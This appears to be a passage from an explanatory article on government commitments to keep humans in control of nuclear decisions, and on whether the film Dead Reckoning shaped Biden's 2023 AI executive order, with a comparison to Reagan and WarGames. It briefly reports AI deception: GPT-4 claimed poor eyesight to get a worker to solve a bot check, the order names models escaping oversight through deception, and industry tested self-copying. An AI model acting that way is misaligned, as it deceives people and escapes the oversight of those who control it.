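Governments have made several commitments on the subject, nearly all about delegation. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding. Vaddi, who was in government at the time, would not call it an agreement, because each side just put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting.

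In 2022, the United States went further by promising to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" at least touches on the risk that a president receives distorted information, and the later statement with China has no equivalent wording.

In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, which rules out full delegation to AI. Another is checking that messages from commanders are authentic, which a forger would have to defeat. But the section limits only how the United States uses its own AI. It adds no new barrier against an outside program trying to break in, and it doesn't address the risk of a president receiving bad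 advice.

The newest commitment is the least certain. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this. Both sides could also honor the commitment while letting officers approve whatever the AI proposes.

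France and Britain have also promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, according to Horowitz (2026). That leaves Russia as the only one of the five major nuclear powers without such a commitment.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) considers human control necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what it means. He wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and to allow independent audits. Shanahan's narrower proposal, aimed at distortion, would require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it.

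## Whether the first film influenced US policy on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad set of instructions on AI for companies and federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. That morning, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Within days, several news sites treated the film as a cause of the order.

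### What the Associated Press reported

The film takes up two short paragraphs of a long article by Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*. Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who coordinated the administration's work on AI and watched the film with the president. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

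Most of the article describes months of meetings. Biden's science advisory council and his cabinet each discussed AI twice. He questioned technology executives, and in June he told a group of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about how AI could explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods. He also saw fake images of himself and his dog, read some bad AI-generated poetry and heard cloned voices, which a program can produce from three seconds of recording. On the Thursday before the signing, he reviewed the order with his aides in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and took 70.

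Boak and O'Brien attribute one part of the order, the priority given to labelling and watermarking whatever AI produces, to fake images and sounds Biden had seen and heard, not to the film. They mention the Camp David weekend as a sign that he couldn't get away from the subject even when he was relaxing.

### What the dates allow

The film influenced the order only if Biden saw it before he signed, it made him more worried, and the extra worry changed the order's timing or contents.

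Biden certainly saw the film before he signed the order, because the report that he had seen it appeared that morning. Nobody has given the date he saw it. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, call it unclear and note only that the film came out on 12 July. He could have seen it even earlier, since presidents sometimes see films before their release. President Reagan watched *Octopussy* at Camp David on 21 May 1983, almost three weeks before it opened in American cinemas, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he watched.

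Work on the order was under way by 21 July, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order to go with them, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the administration was "currently developing" it. The film had then been in cinemas for nine days, including one weekend.

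The film almost certainly didn't start Biden's interest in AI. He had already told AI executives in May that companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale. The film could still have sped up the work or changed a provision between July and October.

Reed's remark is the only evidence that the film made Biden more worried about AI. Reed sounds half joking, and assumes that Biden was probably worried already. At the signing, Biden talked about voice cloning instead. Kilander (2023), in *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, quotes him on hearing a clone of his own voice: "When the hell did I say that?" Biden then warned that criminals could use a cloned voice to convince people that a relative was in trouble and needed money.

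No published draft, memo or witness connects any change in the order to the film. Biden did press his staff to work faster than government usually does, but according to Boak and O'Brien, he did so because he thought Washington had been late to deal with social media and that young Americans were now suffering as a result.

### Whether anything like the Entity is in the order

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as harms that careless use of AI could make worse, and much of the rest concerns consumers, workers, privacy and civil rights. Unions and civil rights groups allied with the Democrats were pressing the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing, and they didn't need a film to prompt them. The American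 Civil Liberties Union was one of the groups that met with officials.

One passage does bring the Entity to mind. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and it gives three examples of how:

- The model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
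- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets automatically.
- It could escape human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests.

The Entity breaks into computer systems worldwide and deceives the Sevastopol's crew with a submarine that isn't there. The drafters had a simpler source for both ideas, because AI companies were already testing for such behavior. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report described a test in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The July commitments covered tests for biological and cyber risks, as WilmerHale notes, and also included examining whether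 models could copy themselves. Seven companies could hardly have negotiated all that in the nine days after the film opened.

The definition mentions nuclear weapons as something that AI might help a person build. It doesn't mention an AI seizing existing arsenals, and *Dead Reckoning* doesn't depict that either.

### How an aside became a cause

Fortune carried the Associated Press report on the day of the signing. Two days later it published Hagy and Jones's article, whose headline calls the film "a key factor" behind the order. The article itself makes the weaker claim that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign, and adds that the order was months in the making and that AI had alarmed him before he saw the film.

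Other outlets went further. ComicBook.com wrote that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" after watching the film. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on Military.com, attributed the claim that the film inspired him to a White House official, although Reed had not said this. The Blaze's *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* attributed it to Biden himself. That article and The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* both misidentified Reed as chief of staff, a post that Jeff Zients held. The A.V. Club's article says further down that the film was not the only thing that convinced Biden.

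The story also reached Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. He reposted his old notes on the film as *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*, citing its "new historical importance", and said, at least partly as a joke, that it now deserved a much higher rating.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has written a book on zombies and international relations, objected to all this in the week of the signing. He does not dismiss the idea that popular culture can affect policy. *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* praises the Associated Press report and concludes from it that the film's part in the order was "modest at best". Drezner thinks the reporters had good reason to include the anecdote, since readers know more about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI. The trouble began when other outlets built whole stories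 around the anecdote and left out the meetings. The anecdote then became what social scientists call a stylized fact, a simplified finding that people repeat without its qualifications.

Drezner lists six headlines and reports that their articles add nothing about the order to what the Associated Press had published. He suspects that the fake images and voices made more of an impression on Biden and that the film made more of an impression on Reed, though he calls this speculative.

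He is a little harsh in writing that all six headlines suggest the film inspired the order. Several say only that it made Biden more worried about AI, which is close to what Reed said. Entertainment Weekly's headline has Biden signing the order "after watching" the film, which is accurate but could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the film inspired the order. His complaint better fits the headlines in Fortune and The Blaze, which are not on his list.

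### The case for a modest effect

Reed was in the room, spoke on the record, and didn't have to bring up the film. He also knew the policy work well enough to have some idea of what was influencing the president. If Drezner is right that the film affected Reed more than Biden, that could still count as influence on policy, because Reed was running the work.

The film may have made Biden's briefings more vivid. He had heard real software copy a voice, and The A.V. Club points out that the Entity does the same to Benji to mislead Hunt. Biden had just learned that three seconds of recording were enough, and in the film he could watch an enemy use the technique against a spy in the middle of a mission. This is a guess about how people take in information, but a reasonable one, and it could be true even if the film didn't change the text of the order.

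Reed may instead have chosen the film to illustrate a worry that he and Biden already had. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how American defense officials draw on popular films to explain what is at stake with AI, and calls such references "rhetorical repertoires". Reed was describing a long, technical order to reporters, and their readers would recognize a villain from a Tom Cruise film.

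The film most likely reinforced the worry for one man or both, but had little effect on the order.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

There is better evidence that a film influenced policy forty years earlier, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager hacks into the computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened on 3 June 1983 and, according to the Reagan Library's list, Reagan watched it the next day.

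Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with participants and Reagan's archives. The following Wednesday, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his security advisers and 16 members of Congress. He put down his notes, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." A series of memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

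Government records support parts of this. A declassified draft of the directive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small working group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August, less than three months after the screening. The new draft also covered computers, which the officer who filled in the sheet thought "significantly changes the scope" of the policy.

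The sheet doesn't mention *WarGames*, but its writer had little reason to bring up a film. The writer called the proposed role of the National Security Agency (NSA) controversial and wanted to avoid a repeat of an earlier directive, which had come out without enough consultation among the affected agencies. Congress was also pressing for new rules on computer security. According to testimony by its audit office, the GAO, a House subcommittee report of April 1984 stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security. The directive therefore had more than one cause, and the connection between Reagan's question and the working group depends on Kaplan's account.

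*WarGames* brought to a president's attention a problem that specialists already knew about. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and look through its files. When the film's screenwriters asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and became the directive's main author, was an old friend of Ware's. Latham also knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that those countries might one day do the same to the United States.

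Biden saw the film and issued an order, but the steps that connected Reagan's screening to his order are missing in Biden's case. Biden isn't known to have asked anyone whether the Entity was possible, and no general or scientist studied the question for him. He also had less need to ask, because his advisers had been talking to him about AI for months, whereas Reagan surprised his advisers with a danger that most of them hadn't considered.

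Even Reagan's directive did not last in its original form. It put the NSA in charge of securing computers across government and business, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, got a law passed to override the directive.

### Revocation and later commentary

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In June 2026, Trump signed an AI order that expands the government's voluntary oversight of advanced models. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's return to some of the same measures suggests that the case for them never depended much on Biden having seen the film.

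Biden had seen the first film, in which an AI lies, steals secrets and sinks a submarine. *The Final Reckoning*, in which the AI captures nuclear arsenals, opened four months after his order was revoked, too late to affect either the order or his 2024 statement with Xi on human control of nuclear weapons.

The sequel does not seem to have led to any new evidence about the Camp David screening. Modern Diplomacy's *How Possible is 'Mission-Impossible'* compares the technology in both films with existing technology and ends by asking world leaders for binding rules on AI, but it mentions neither Biden nor his order. It uses the films to explain a danger to readers, much as Reed did. The Associated Press, which first reported the screening, published a guide to films about AI in July 2026. The guide, *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026), retells the story of Reagan and *WarGames*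 but does not mention Biden or *Mission: Impossible*.
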